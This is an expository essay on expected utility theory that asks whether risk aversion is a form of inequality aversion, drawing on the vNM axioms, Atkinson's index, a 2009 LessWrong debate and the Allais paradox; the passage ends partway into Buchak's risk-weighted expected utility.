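# Whether Risk Aversion in Expected-Utility Agents Is a Form of Inequality Aversion

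## Utility, goodness and risk aversion

Expected utility theory is the leading account of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest sum of utilities weighted by probability. Such an agent can be risk-averse, giving up some average gain to narrow the range of possible results. An egalitarian makes what looks like a similar trade between people, accepting a somewhat smaller total so that nobody ends up far behind. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether risk aversion is a form of inequality aversion, and much of the disagreement comes from using "utility" to mean several different things.

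An agent with no other wealth can choose between $40 for sure and a fair coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The toss pays $50 on average. If the agent's utility for m dollars is u(m) = √m, the $40 has a utility of √40, about 6.32, while the toss has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. The agent therefore takes the $40, even though the toss pays $10 more on average.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

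In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (vNM) showed that any agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions, or axioms, chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function, so we need not suppose that the agent actually calculates square roots.

Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This can be hard to meet because an agent may have no view on some choices, such as the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) of teaching two more people to read or letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Transitivity requires that if an agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C. An agent that breaks this rule by preferring C to A will swap C for B, swap B for A,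 and then pay to get C back.

Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B. This means no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it. Many people accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, yet they balk at the idea of a gamble between $10 and death.

Independence is the axiom that matters most for what follows. An agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities, so whatever the two gambles have in common doesn't affect the comparison. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson shows why expected utility needs this. If C comes with probability q in both gambles, the agent compares p·u(A) + q·u(C) with p·u(B) + q·u(C), and the C terms cancel. Without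 an axiom like this, the value of a gamble could not be a sum with one term for each outcome.

By the theorem, preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u whose expectation ranks all the gambles in the agent's order of preference. The theorem also requires a technical assumption that only the final probabilities matter, so a prize that depends on winning three fair coin tosses in a row is worth the same as a one-in-eight chance of that prize in a single draw. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and degrees of different sizes.

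We can measure a person's utilities by offering her gambles. Suppose she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then look for the lottery between those two that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives her a ¾ chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is ¾. Similarly, the agent with u = √m is indifferent between $25 for sure and the coin toss for $100, so on a scale with $0 at 0 and $100 at 1, $25 has a utility of ½.

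It's tempting to read this as the discovery that $25 is half as good for the agent as $100. The theorem does not license that. The economists Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, take an agent who prefers $500 for sure to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In terms of her utility function,

½u(1,000) + ½u(0) < u(500),

which rearranges to

u(1,000) − u(500) < u(500) − u(0).

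The second line only restates the first, as Mongin and Pivato point out, although it looks like a report that the second $500 does her less good than the first. Cubing the expected utility of every gamble leaves the agent's ranking unchanged, although the new numbers are no longer expectations. With u = √m, the step from $0 to $500 adds 22.4 units and the step from $500 to $1,000 adds 9.3. After cubing, the lower step adds about 11,200 and the upper one about 20,400. The same preferences are compatible with either step being bigger, and deciding which is bigger requires a further premise about what the numbers measure.

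The theorem also provides no basis for comparing how good an outcome is for different people. Two travellers can have identical preferences over every lottery of holidays even if one thinks Cardiff is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad option.

### Resources, goodness and utility

There are therefore three quantities to distinguish. Resources, m, are things an observer can count, such as dollars, cups of coffee or hectares. Goodness, g, is how good an outcome is for someone, and is assumed to be measurable in principle without looking at any choices between gambles. Utility, u, is the vNM number constructed from such choices. Some hold that u measures g and others deny it, but g does not appear in the axioms.

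An agent that maximises expected utility is risk-averse in money when its utility u is a concave function of money m, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If u is the square root of m, the first $25 adds 5 units of utility, and the next $75 adds only 5 more.

Jensen's inequality explains why this shape produces caution. If u is concave, the utility of a gamble's average payoff is at least as high as the gamble's expected utility, so the agent never prefers a gamble to receiving its average payoff for sure. The coin toss has an average payoff of $50, and √50 is about 7.07, which is higher than the toss's expected utility of 5. The agent therefore prefers $50 for sure to the toss.

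The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the gamble. Here it is $25, because √25 = 5. The risk premium is the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent, and it measures how much the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. Here it is also $25. The agent prefers any sure sum above $25 to the toss, which is why $40 was enough.

These figures depend on what the agent already owns. If the same agent has $1,000 in savings and faces the same choice, taking the $40 yields √1,040, or 32.25, while the toss yields the average of √1,100 and √1,000, or 32.39, so the agent now gambles. Its utility function hasn't changed, but the curve is nearly straight over this range.

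The usual gauge of this local bend comes from Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and carries the name of the economist Kenneth Arrow as well. In the notation of Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, it is

r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w),

where w is wealth, u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of utility. For the square root, r(w) = 1/(2w), so the measure is 0.005 at a wealth of $100 and 0.00005 at $10,000. For a small risk with an average of zero, the premium is roughly half the variance times r. A toss to win or lose $10 has a variance of 100, so the agent would pay about 25 cents to avoid it at a wealth of $100, and about a quarter of a cent at $10,000. Multiplying r by wealth gives a measure for risks that scale with what the agent owns, and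 for the square root that number is ½ at every level.

An expected-utility maximiser is still risk-neutral with respect to utility. As Stefánsson stresses, it is indifferent between a sure outcome with a utility of 5 and any gamble with an expected utility of 5. Calling an agent "risk-averse" is therefore incomplete without naming the quantity it is averse to risking. The French economist Maurice Allais thought a rational person might also care about the spread of utility, and the choices he used to make this point violate the independence axiom.

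### Preferring evenness, or needing less

Inequality aversion is also defined over a quantity. Its standard test is the transfer principle of the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, under which moving some of the quantity from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves the distribution, provided that nothing is lost and the giver does not end up below the receiver. If one person has $100 and another has nothing, moving $30 leaves them with $70 and $30. The total is still $100, and anyone averse to inequality in money counts the change as an improvement.

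But someone can favour that transfer without caring about evenness. Suppose the goodness of m dollars is √m for each of the two people. Suppose also that their goodness can be compared on a single scale, which the vNM theorem doesn't establish. Total goodness is √100 + √0 = 10 before the transfer and √70 + √30, about 13.8, afterwards. A utilitarian who only adds up goodness will move the money because doing so raises the total, and she would be happy for one person to have it all if that made the total larger. She is therefore averse to inequality in money but indifferent to inequality in goodness.

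The same doubt applies to the agent facing the coin toss. It may prefer the even prospect because it cares about evenness across possible outcomes, or because each additional dollar matters less to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who turn down the same gamble for different reasons. Each can have one cup for sure or a coin toss between two cups and none, and both take the sure cup. The first loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup, so the toss offers only half a chance of the same benefit. The second could happily drink several cups, each as pleasant as the last, but hates to put a guaranteed cup at risk. The toss and the sure cup offer him the same expected pleasure, and he turns the toss down because its outcomes are spread out.

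One can build the same pair of agents for the opening choice. The first has goodness g = √m and maximises expected goodness, so u = g. It takes the $40 because $40 brings 6.32 units of goodness and the toss brings 5 on average. The second is a miser for whom every dollar does the same amount of good, so g = m, but whose utility is u = √g. He also takes the $40, although the toss has an expected goodness of 50 and the $40 brings only 40. Both agents have u(m) = √m, so they share a certainty equivalent of $25 for the toss, have the same Arrow–Pratt measure at every level of wealth, and rank all gambles over money the same way. Only the miser is risk-averse in goodness, and he satisfies all four axioms.

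Many economists have seen no need to go further. If the theory only has to represent and predict choices, and two agents always choose alike, then it doesn't matter which explanation is true of which agent. Stefánsson sets out the reply that people also use decision theory to explain and recommend choices. Telling someone that she should take an option because it has the highest expected utility requires a utility that exists before her choice and gives her a reason for it. The reply seems right for the question here, since "she is averse to inequality between her possible futures" is a claim about her reasons, and a utility curve that fits both agents equally well can't support it.

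Only evidence from outside the gambles could distinguish the two drinkers. One source is what they report about themselves, and another might be their choices when no risk is involved. The drinker with the high tolerance should be willing to walk as far for his second cup as for his first, if the walk is no more of a nuisance the second time. The other drinker should be unwilling to walk at all for a second cup. Such choices give some evidence about g, but it is only as reliable as the assumption about the walk.

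People's ordinary caution over small bets is much less help. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. An agent that refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 must value the eleventh dollar gained at no more than 10/11 of the tenth-to-last dollar it already owns. If it would still refuse when it was $21 richer, the same discount applies again. Repeating this step shows that the 880th extra dollar is worth at most 1/2,000 of the last dollar owned, a much faster decline than in anyone's need for money.

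Dislike of risk in goodness, though, does not plausibly make up the difference, because Rabin's theorem constrains the whole curve u(m), whatever makes it bend. The miser's kind of caution therefore leads to the same absurdity as the sated drinker's. Rabin suggested that people weigh losses from their current position more heavily than gains, which is an attitude to change and has no obvious connection with evenness.

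## What concave utility implies about spreading outcomes across possible futures

Economists use the same mathematics to measure risk and inequality. In September 1970, the *Journal of Economic Theory* published Anthony Atkinson's paper on when one income distribution is more unequal than another and, in the same issue, Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Increasing Risk*, on when one gamble is riskier than another. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, show that the two papers solve the same problem under different names. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently put forward ideas like Atkinson's in 1969 (Aaberge et al., 2017).

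### The match between risk and inequality

Suppose a distribution consists of the amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with weights p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that add up to 1. Both papers evaluate it by

W = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

W is an agent's expected utility when the weights are the probabilities of possible futures, and a measure of social welfare, the average of u across people, when the weights are shares of a population. In the social case, a single evaluator applies the same u to everybody. Gajdos and Weymark point out that this u need not be anyone's actual utility function. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes it as a summary of the value judgements of a hypothetical independent judge.

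The rest of the match follows from the formula:

| Across possible futures | Across people |
|---|---|
| A possible future | A person, or a group who all have the same amount |
| The future's probability | The group's share of the population |
| Risk aversion (u is concave) | Inequality aversion (u is concave) |
| A mean-preserving spread | A transfer from a poorer person to a richer one |
| The certainty equivalent | The equally distributed equivalent |
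| The risk premium divided by the average | Atkinson's index of inequality |

A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a gamble towards both ends without changing the average. An example is replacing an even chance of 6 or 4 with an even chance of 9 or 1. If 6 and 4 are instead the holdings of two people, the same change takes 3 from the poorer person and gives it to the richer one, which is a Pigou–Dalton transfer in reverse.

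An agent with u = √g that faces an even chance of 9 or 1 units of goodness has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. Since √4 is also 2, the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 4 units, which is one unit less than the gamble's average of 5.

Suppose next that two people have 9 and 1, and that a judge evaluates their situation with the same square root function. The average of √9 and √1 is 2, so the judge would find it just as good if both people had 4. That 4 is Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent. His index is 1 minus that equivalent divided by the mean, so here it is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. In the judge's view, society could lose a fifth of its total, going from 10 to 8, and be no worse off if the two people shared the remainder equally.

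The square root is one member of a family. Atkinson's index uses the equivalent

(average of xᵏ)^(1/k),

where k is at most 1 and a lower k means more aversion to inequality. With k = 1 the judge cares only about the total, so the equivalent for 9 and 1 is 5 and the index is 0. With k = ½ we get the 4 and 0.2 above. At k = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, √(9 × 1) = 3, and the index rises to 0.4. With k = −1 the equivalent is 1.8 and the index 0.64, and as k falls further the equivalent approaches 1, the amount the worse-off person has. An agent facing the gamble would have the same equivalents if its relative risk aversion, the Arrow–Pratt measure multiplied by wealth, were 1 − k. The United Nations has used a geometric mean in its Human Development Index since 2010, as Michaeli, in *On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’*, notes.

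Atkinson's index also needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which money has but goodness may not. If we add 10 to every level of goodness without changing the agent's choices, the two outcomes become 19 and 11, and the sure outcome that the agent finds equally good becomes 14. The index then falls from 0.2 to 1 − 14/15, or about 0.07.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that several natural definitions of "riskier" are equivalent. Suppose two gambles X and Y have the same average payoff. Then every agent with a concave utility function likes X at least as much as Y if and only if adding noise to X can produce Y, where the noise averages zero whatever X turns out to be. This is also equivalent to a series of mean-preserving spreads leading from X to Y, or at least arbitrarily close to Y. When the gambles have finitely many payoffs, the series reaches Y exactly, and *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization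 of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) gives a simple way to construct it.

In the example of 6 or 4, the noise is a second gamble that follows the first. If the agent draws 6, it has to swap it for a ⅝ chance of 9 and a ⅜ chance of 1, which averages 6. If it draws 4, it has to swap it for a ⅜ chance of 9 and a ⅝ chance of 1, which averages 4. Overall, the agent has an even chance of 9 or 1. Every risk-averse agent would rather avoid the second gamble, because it adds risk without raising the average.

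Atkinson reached the same ordering by studying inequality. He used the Lorenz curve, which shows what share of the total the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of the population hold. If two distributions have the same mean and every inequality-averse judge likes the first at least as much as the second, then the first distribution's Lorenz curve is nowhere below the second's.

Variance, the standard statistical measure of spread, gives a different ordering. The even chance of 9 or 1 has the same mean, 5, as a gamble that pays 0 with probability ⅓ and 7.5 otherwise, but its variance is 16 rather than 12.5. The agent with u = √g still prefers the even chance, which gives an expected utility of 2, compared with about 1.83 for the other gamble. An agent with u = 20g − g², which is also concave, prefers the other gamble.

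The Lorenz curves of these two distributions cross. In a society where half the people have 9 and half have 1, the poorest third hold about 7% of the total and the poorest half hold 10%. In a society where a third have nothing and the rest have 7.5, the poorest third hold 0% and the poorest half hold 25%. *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* explains that whenever Lorenz curves cross, some inequality-averse people will prefer one distribution and some the other. So if we know only that an agent is averse to unevenness, we can infer that it dislikes mean-preserving spreads, but we can't tell which option it prefers in many other comparisons.

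### Evenness in money, goodness and utility

An expected-utility maximiser dislikes mean-preserving spreads of a quantity exactly when its utility is a strictly concave function of that quantity. Agents differ in whether they meet this condition for money and for goodness. No agent meets it for utility, because every expected-utility maximiser is risk-neutral about utility.

The agent therefore prefers an even spread of money across possible futures if u is concave in m, and an even spread of goodness only if u is concave in g, but it never prefers an even spread of u.

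Either of the conditions for money and goodness can hold without the other. We can write u(m) = v(g(m)), where g turns money into goodness and v turns goodness into utility. Only g is curved for the sated coffee drinker, and only v is curved for the miser.

Some agents who are risk-averse in money seek risk in goodness. Suppose goodness is the fourth root of money, m, and utility is the square of goodness, so that u = √m again. This agent can choose between $16 for sure and an even chance of $81 or nothing. The $16 brings 2 units of goodness, while the gamble brings 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. The agent takes the gamble because its expected utility is 4.5, compared with 4 for the $16, even though the gamble has a lower average and a wider spread of goodness. The agent is still risk-averse in money, since it values a gamble with an average payoff of $40.50 at only $20.25. Risk aversion in money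 therefore does not establish whether an agent likes or dislikes an uneven spread of goodness.

### The 2009 exchange on LessWrong

In 2009, users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, debated whether expected utility can favour even outcomes across possible futures. In *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, PhilGoetz (2009) took u to be the utility of a single outcome, which already includes diminishing returns and all the agent's other preferences. An agent that maximises expected u is indifferent between giving two equally likely future selves utilities of 10 and 0 and giving them 5 each. It would also rather give 101 to one of ten equally likely future selves and 0 to the other nine than give 10 to each.

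An average utilitarian, who ranks societies by the average utility of their members, makes the same judgement about people. PhilGoetz inferred that if the four axioms hold for one person's gambles, they probably hold for a society too, in which case average utilitarianism is correct. He found this shocking because it means that equality of utility has no value, even among people who are equal in other respects.

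One commenter answered that a person who wants utility spread more evenly among her future selves may have a different utility function from the one she thought she had. If f is an increasing concave function, she can maximise the expectation of f(u), and by Jensen's inequality she will favour evenness in u. Another example in the thread used f(u) = ln(u + 1). A 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 0 then have an expected value of about 1.20, whereas 5 for sure has a value of about 1.79, so she prefers the even distribution. PhilGoetz replied that this person is no longer maximising expected utility, because maximising it requires not wanting utility to be spread evenly among one's future selves.

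This part of the dispute is only about what "utility" means. The commenter uses u for a scale that already has some meaning, such as how well each future self fares, and lets the agent maximise the expectation of a concave function of u. PhilGoetz reserves the word "utility" for the function whose expectation the agent maximises. Both can accept that an agent may be averse to spread in the commenter's u but never in PhilGoetz's.

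In PhilGoetz's usage, an outcome gets the number 5 because the agent finds it exactly as good as an even chance of the outcomes numbered 10 and 0, just as the traveller's indifference fixed the number for Bangkok. So 10 in one future and 0 in an equally likely other is as good as 5 in both because of how the numbers are assigned, not because of a discovery about fairness. But an average utilitarian who is indifferent between giving two people 10 and 0 and giving them 5 each is making a moral claim about people whose welfare we could measure in some other way.

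The inference to average utilitarianism fails for a related reason. If we apply the axioms to distributions of welfare across people, the theorem implies that we should rank societies by the average of some function f of each person's welfare, but as one commenter insisted, the axioms don't restrict f. If f is the square root, a society of two people with welfare 9 and 1 scores 2, and a society with 5 and 5 scores about 2.24. Someone who ranks societies this way satisfies all four axioms and still prefers the more equal society, although average welfare is 5 in both. They can therefore reject average utilitarianism and still define rationality as expectation maximization, contrary to PhilGoetz's conclusion: "Either become an average utilitarian; or stop defining rationality as expectation maximization."

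Another disagreement concerns whether the axioms should apply to people at all. The user Wei Dai objected to applying independence to populations, where it requires that if one group of people is better than another, it must remain better when we add the same further people to both. Someone who cares about equality can reasonably deny this. For example, a judge who wants only the smallest range of welfare prefers a group with welfare levels of 4 and 5 to a group with 8 and 10, because the ranges are 1 and 2. If we add a person with 9 to each group, the ranges become 5 and 2, so her preference reverses.

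The user gjm agreed that assuming independence for people assumes the controversial part of what PhilGoetz wanted to prove. He then raised the same objection to the original theorem. If it is not obviously irrational to want less variance in the outcomes one faces, independence may assume too much about gambles as well. The economist Peter Diamond had objected to independence for social choices in 1967, in reply to John Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism, while Allais questioned it for individual gambles.

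PhilGoetz accepted Wei Dai's and gjm's comments but thought they reinforced his choice between average utilitarianism and abandoning expected utility. The example of the judge with the square root shows that they don't, but they do leave a real challenge. Anyone who rejects independence for people because gaps between people matter has to explain why gaps between possible futures should not matter in the same way. One commenter raised nearly the same question, asking whether it is irrational to deny an axiom for possible worlds if one may rationally deny it for distributions of welfare.

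PhilGoetz also gave a more concrete example. Betty and Veronica live in a nursing home, and you have one balloon to give away each day. Both like balloons, Veronica slightly more, and neither ever remembers who had the balloon the day before. If giving it to Veronica is better, independence implies that giving it to her for certain is better than any mixture, including one you may be tempted to choose, in which Veronica gets it with probability 0.8 and Betty with probability 0.2. PhilGoetz thought you must either be content for Veronica to get the balloon every day or reject expectation maximisation.

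A reply in the thread points out that you can assign utility to the whole history of who gets the balloons, and give a lower value to histories in which Betty gets none. You would then draw up a schedule that favours Veronica moderately, while still maximising expected utility. PhilGoetz had allowed for this when he said that the utility of a single outcome can include terms for inequity within it. An expected-utility maximiser can't give weight to inequity between different outcomes, only one of which will happen. The balloons over many days are all part of one outcome, so the case does not test that restriction.

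### Priority for worse futures and aversion to gaps

The restriction comes from independence, which requires the agent to ignore whatever two options have in common. As a result, each possible future adds its probability times its utility, p × u, to the value of a prospect, and that amount does not depend on the other futures.

Suppose there are three equally likely futures. One option gives 4 units of goodness in each of the first two, and the other gives 9 in the first and 2 in the second. Both options give c units in the third. An agent with utility u = √g, where g is the amount of goodness, compares √4 + √4 = 4 with √9 + √2 ≈ 4.41 and chooses the second option, whatever the value of c.

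By contrast, a judge who uses the Gini index, the most popular measure of inequality, weights people's amounts by rank. Gajdos and Weymark show that her equally distributed equivalent is the weighted sum. With three people, the weights are 1/9 for the richest, 3/9 for the middle person and 5/9 for the poorest. If the third person has nothing, she values giving the other two 4 each at 16/9 and giving them 9 and 2 at 15/9, so she prefers 4 each. If the third person has 10, the values are 42/9 and 47/9, so she prefers 9 and 2. Her preference reverses because the person with 9 is no longer the richest, which triples the weight on that 9. The economist Menahem Yaari proposed the same kind of rule for gambles, and an agent that follows it violates independence.

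The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a similar distinction in ethics in lectures in 1991. Egalitarians object to the gap between people. On what Parfit called the priority view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, regardless of how they compare with others. Someone who holds this view would think it just as urgent to help a person in poor health if everyone else were in poor health too.

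McCarthy (2012), in *Risk-Free Approaches to the Priority View*, gives the usual formal definition. The best outcome is the one that maximises

w(g₁) + w(g₂) + … + w(gₙ),

where gᵢ is how good the outcome is for person i and w is increasing and strictly concave. Raising one person from 0 to 1 adds the same amount whether the other person is at 0 or at 10. But if the other person is at 10, raising her from 0 to 1 adds more than raising her from 9 to 10.

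If we replace people with possible futures and weight each term by its probability, we get an expected-utility maximiser whose u is concave in goodness. If u is the square root of goodness, raising one outcome of an even gamble from 1 to 2 adds ½ × (√2 − 1), about 0.21, to expected utility. The increase is the same whether the other outcome is 9, so that the change narrows the gap, or 1, so that it creates one. An agent that cared about gaps between its possible futures would value these two improvements differently.

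The same contrast appears when the better outcome is cut. Replacing an even chance of 9 or 1 with a certain 1 closes the gap completely but improves neither future. Egalitarians must find something good about the analogous change between people, which Parfit thought was a serious problem for them. This is known as the levelling-down objection. Moderate egalitarians can say that the change is worse overall despite the gain in equality. For the expected-utility maximiser, there is no gain to weigh against the fall in expected utility from 2 to 1.

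The resemblance to priority has limits, because philosophers disagree about whether the priority view is a separate view at all. Broome argued that it is meaningless, and McCarthy argued that nobody can make sense of it without bringing in risk. One difficulty is that claims about how much a benefit adds presuppose a scale for the goodness of whole distributions. The judge who uses the square root could measure goodness by the equally distributed equivalent instead of the average of √g without changing her ranking of distributions. But on the new scale, raising one person from 1 to 2 adds about 0.46 if the other person has 1 and about 0.87 if the other has 9. We therefore cannot infer from a ranking that a benefit counts equally whatever others have.

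Atkinson's index lets us describe the same ranking in terms of inequality. The equivalent is the mean multiplied by 1 minus the index, so a judge who values 9 and 1 at 4 can say that she starts from the average of 5 and deducts a fifth for inequality. McCarthy reports that Tungodden classes priority rankings as a special kind of egalitarian ranking, while Jensen treats the two as distinct.

The example with three futures concerns only which option the agent prefers, so it does not depend on these choices of scale or wording. The result in the third future can't reverse an expected-utility maximiser's choice between getting 4 in both of the other futures and getting 9 in one and 2 in the other. Its caution is therefore closer to giving priority to worse futures than to minding the gaps between them. This comparison holds only for agents whose u is concave in goodness. An agent that is cautious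 only because extra money does it less good gives no special priority to worse futures.

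## Allais and the claim that the spread of utility matters in itself

An expected-utility maximiser values each possible future without regard to the others, so the gaps between them cannot matter to it. Maurice Allais thought a perfectly rational person could care about those gaps. His best-known argument rests on a pair of choices that he devised in 1952 and published in 1953.

### The two choices

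In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) presents the choices as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and a single draw. You first choose between A and B, then between C and D in a separate lottery. Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
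| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People typically choose A and D. A guarantees a fortune, and they don't want to risk it for a 10% chance of a larger one. With C and D, they will probably win nothing either way, so they accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a much bigger prize.

No assignment of utilities fits both answers. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means that

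u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the curvature of u, since the argument assumes nothing about the three numbers. Someone who gets little out of the second to fifth millions has a good reason to choose A, but she should then choose C for the same reason.

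The answers conflict with independence. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, treats those 11 tickets in B and D as a lottery of their own, with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. By independence, anyone who prefers $1 million to this lottery should choose A and C, and anyone who prefers the lottery should choose B and D. The argument also assumes that people treat a lottery whose prize is another lottery as equivalent to a single draw with the same final probabilities. Most decision theorists have blamed independence rather than this assumption, partly because alternatives to expected utility are easier to develop if they keep the assumption.

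### Whether the common answers are mistakes

In May 1952 Allais attended a conference on risk in Paris, where the American statistician Leonard Savage presented axioms for expected utility. Jallais, Pradier and Teira recount in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions* that Savage, over a private lunch, gave answers that violated his own theory. According to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, he then convinced himself that he had made an error. Under his sure-thing principle, an agent should ignore possible futures in which two options give the same result. If one of tickets 1–89 is drawn, A gives the same result as B, and C the same as D. Only the other 11 tickets should count, and on those tickets the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

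Allais denied that there was any error to correct. The dispute was about what a rational person would choose. Mongin's study of the conference proceedings shows that hardly anybody there thought expected utility described people well, though later economists have mostly used Allais's paradox as evidence that it doesn't. Paul Samuelson, an economist who defended the theory, called it "rather insignificant" as an account of real behaviour. Allais required a rational person to order options consistently, to use objective probabilities where they exist, and to respect dominance, but not to satisfy independence. Respecting dominance means preferring one gamble to another if it gives a better chance of reaching every level of payoff.

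Allais also proposed to learn what rationality permits by observing people whom everyone considers rational. Jallais and colleagues trace this kind of argument to the eighteenth century. Daniel Bernoulli supported his concave utility function by citing the practice of merchants and insurers, and Condorcet replied that a reasonable merchant also insists on being nearly certain not to lose everything.

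Allais sent a questionnaire to about a hundred people with training in probability, and 46% of them violated expected utility on the two choices. Mongin reports rates between 27% and 61% in five later studies. These answers are common but could still be mistakes, so some psychologists tested whether people stand by them on reflection. Slovic and Tversky gave their subjects an argument for each side and let them choose again, and 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would have. When a different group rated the arguments before choosing, its members tended to rate Allais's argument higher but then choose in line with expected utility. MacCrimmon interviewed businessmen about their answers and found that they moved towards independence, but they may have been responding to what they thought the interviewer wanted. It is therefore unclear whether the answers pass Allais's own test.

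Suppes (1959), in *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des postulats et axioms de l'école américaine*, thought that Allais's examples appeal to us because of psychological details that have no place in a general theory of rationality. He added that Allais's shorter list of requirements would make the theory weaker, when we need a stronger one. But a weaker theory, which permits more choices, is worse only if some of the extra choices are irrational, and Allais disputed that they are.

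### Satisfaction and its dispersion

Allais explained the choices with a quantity he called psychological value, or satisfaction. He believed we can measure it without offering anybody a gamble, so it is a version of what we have been calling goodness, g. His questionnaire asked, for instance, whether people preferred inheriting 10 million to nothing more strongly than they preferred inheriting 150 million to 10 million. Such answers directly compare the sizes of two differences in psychological value. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, Allais (1988) claimed that such a scale exists for every subject he analysed, and that no utility function could explain any subject's answers about risk. His evidence for both claims is thin, because he chose the respondents informally and published only selected findings.

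Allais believed that von Neumann and Morgenstern had identified their utility with satisfaction and required a rational person to maximise its average. He thought this unacceptable because it neglects "the probability distribution of psychological values around their mean", which he considered the fundamental psychological element of risk. As Suppes describes his position, Allais did not think it irrational to choose between gambles with the same average satisfaction by looking at their variance. Other things being equal, a prudent person will prefer the gamble with the smaller variance, and a person who enjoys risk will prefer the one with the larger variance.

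This is different from having a concave utility for money. Suppose a person's satisfaction from m dollars is √m. The diminishing value of money then explains why $25 for sure might be enough to make her give up the toss for $100 or nothing. If she is prudent in Allais's sense, she will accept even less, perhaps $20, because the toss leaves her satisfaction uncertain.

Some of the examples in this debate don't separate caution about the spread of utility from caution due to the diminishing utility of money. Clark's *Allais Paradox* illustrates Allais's reasoning with a prudent man who prefers the virtual certainty of £2 million to a one-in-a-billion chance of a quintillion pounds. The long shot has an expected value of £1 billion, but he rejects it because it is practically certain to ruin him. Yet if his satisfaction is the square root of his winnings, the £2 million brings him about 1,414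 units and the long shot brings him 1 unit on average, even if we ignore the ruin. An expected-utility maximiser who didn't care about the spread of utility would therefore make the same choice.

The miser from the first section is a harder problem for Allais, because he dislikes dispersion in goodness and yet satisfies all four axioms. Expected utility theory therefore allows a dislike of dispersion, provided that a curve v, which turns goodness into utility, represents that dislike. Allais rejected this option. According to Mongin, he claimed that the expected utility formula makes sense only if its utilities measure how strongly a person prefers one sure outcome to another, but the axioms do not support that claim.

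Allais gave several arguments against expected utility as a theory of rationality, and Broome (1985), in *A mistaken argument against the expected utility theory of rationality*, showed that one of them fails because of a mathematical error. The error does not affect the contradiction between choosing A and choosing D, which requires only two subtractions. Nor does it affect the modest claim that a rational person may dislike dispersion in satisfaction, which even a defender of expected utility can accept in the miser's case. Allais needed the stronger claim that a rational person may care about dispersion in a way that no curve v can express, and only the pair of choices, of the cases considered so far, bears on that claim.

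Some ways of caring about dispersion do not lead to A and D. Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million bring satisfaction of 0, 1 and 2, and that a person values each option at its average satisfaction minus k times the variance. B has an average of 1.09 and a variance of about 0.10, so she prefers A only if k is above 0.88. D has an average of 0.20 and a variance of 0.36, compared with 0.11 and about 0.10 for C, so she prefers D only if k is below 0.34. No value of k produces both preferences. The rule can also break Allais's own requirement to respect dominance. With k = 0.9, D scores about −0.12, so she would rather have nothing than a free 10% chance of $5 million.

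### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak avoids these problems in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), which builds on earlier work by the economist John Quiggin. Her agent maximises risk-weighted expected utility (REU). List the outcomes of an option from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let pₖ be the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as xₖ. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

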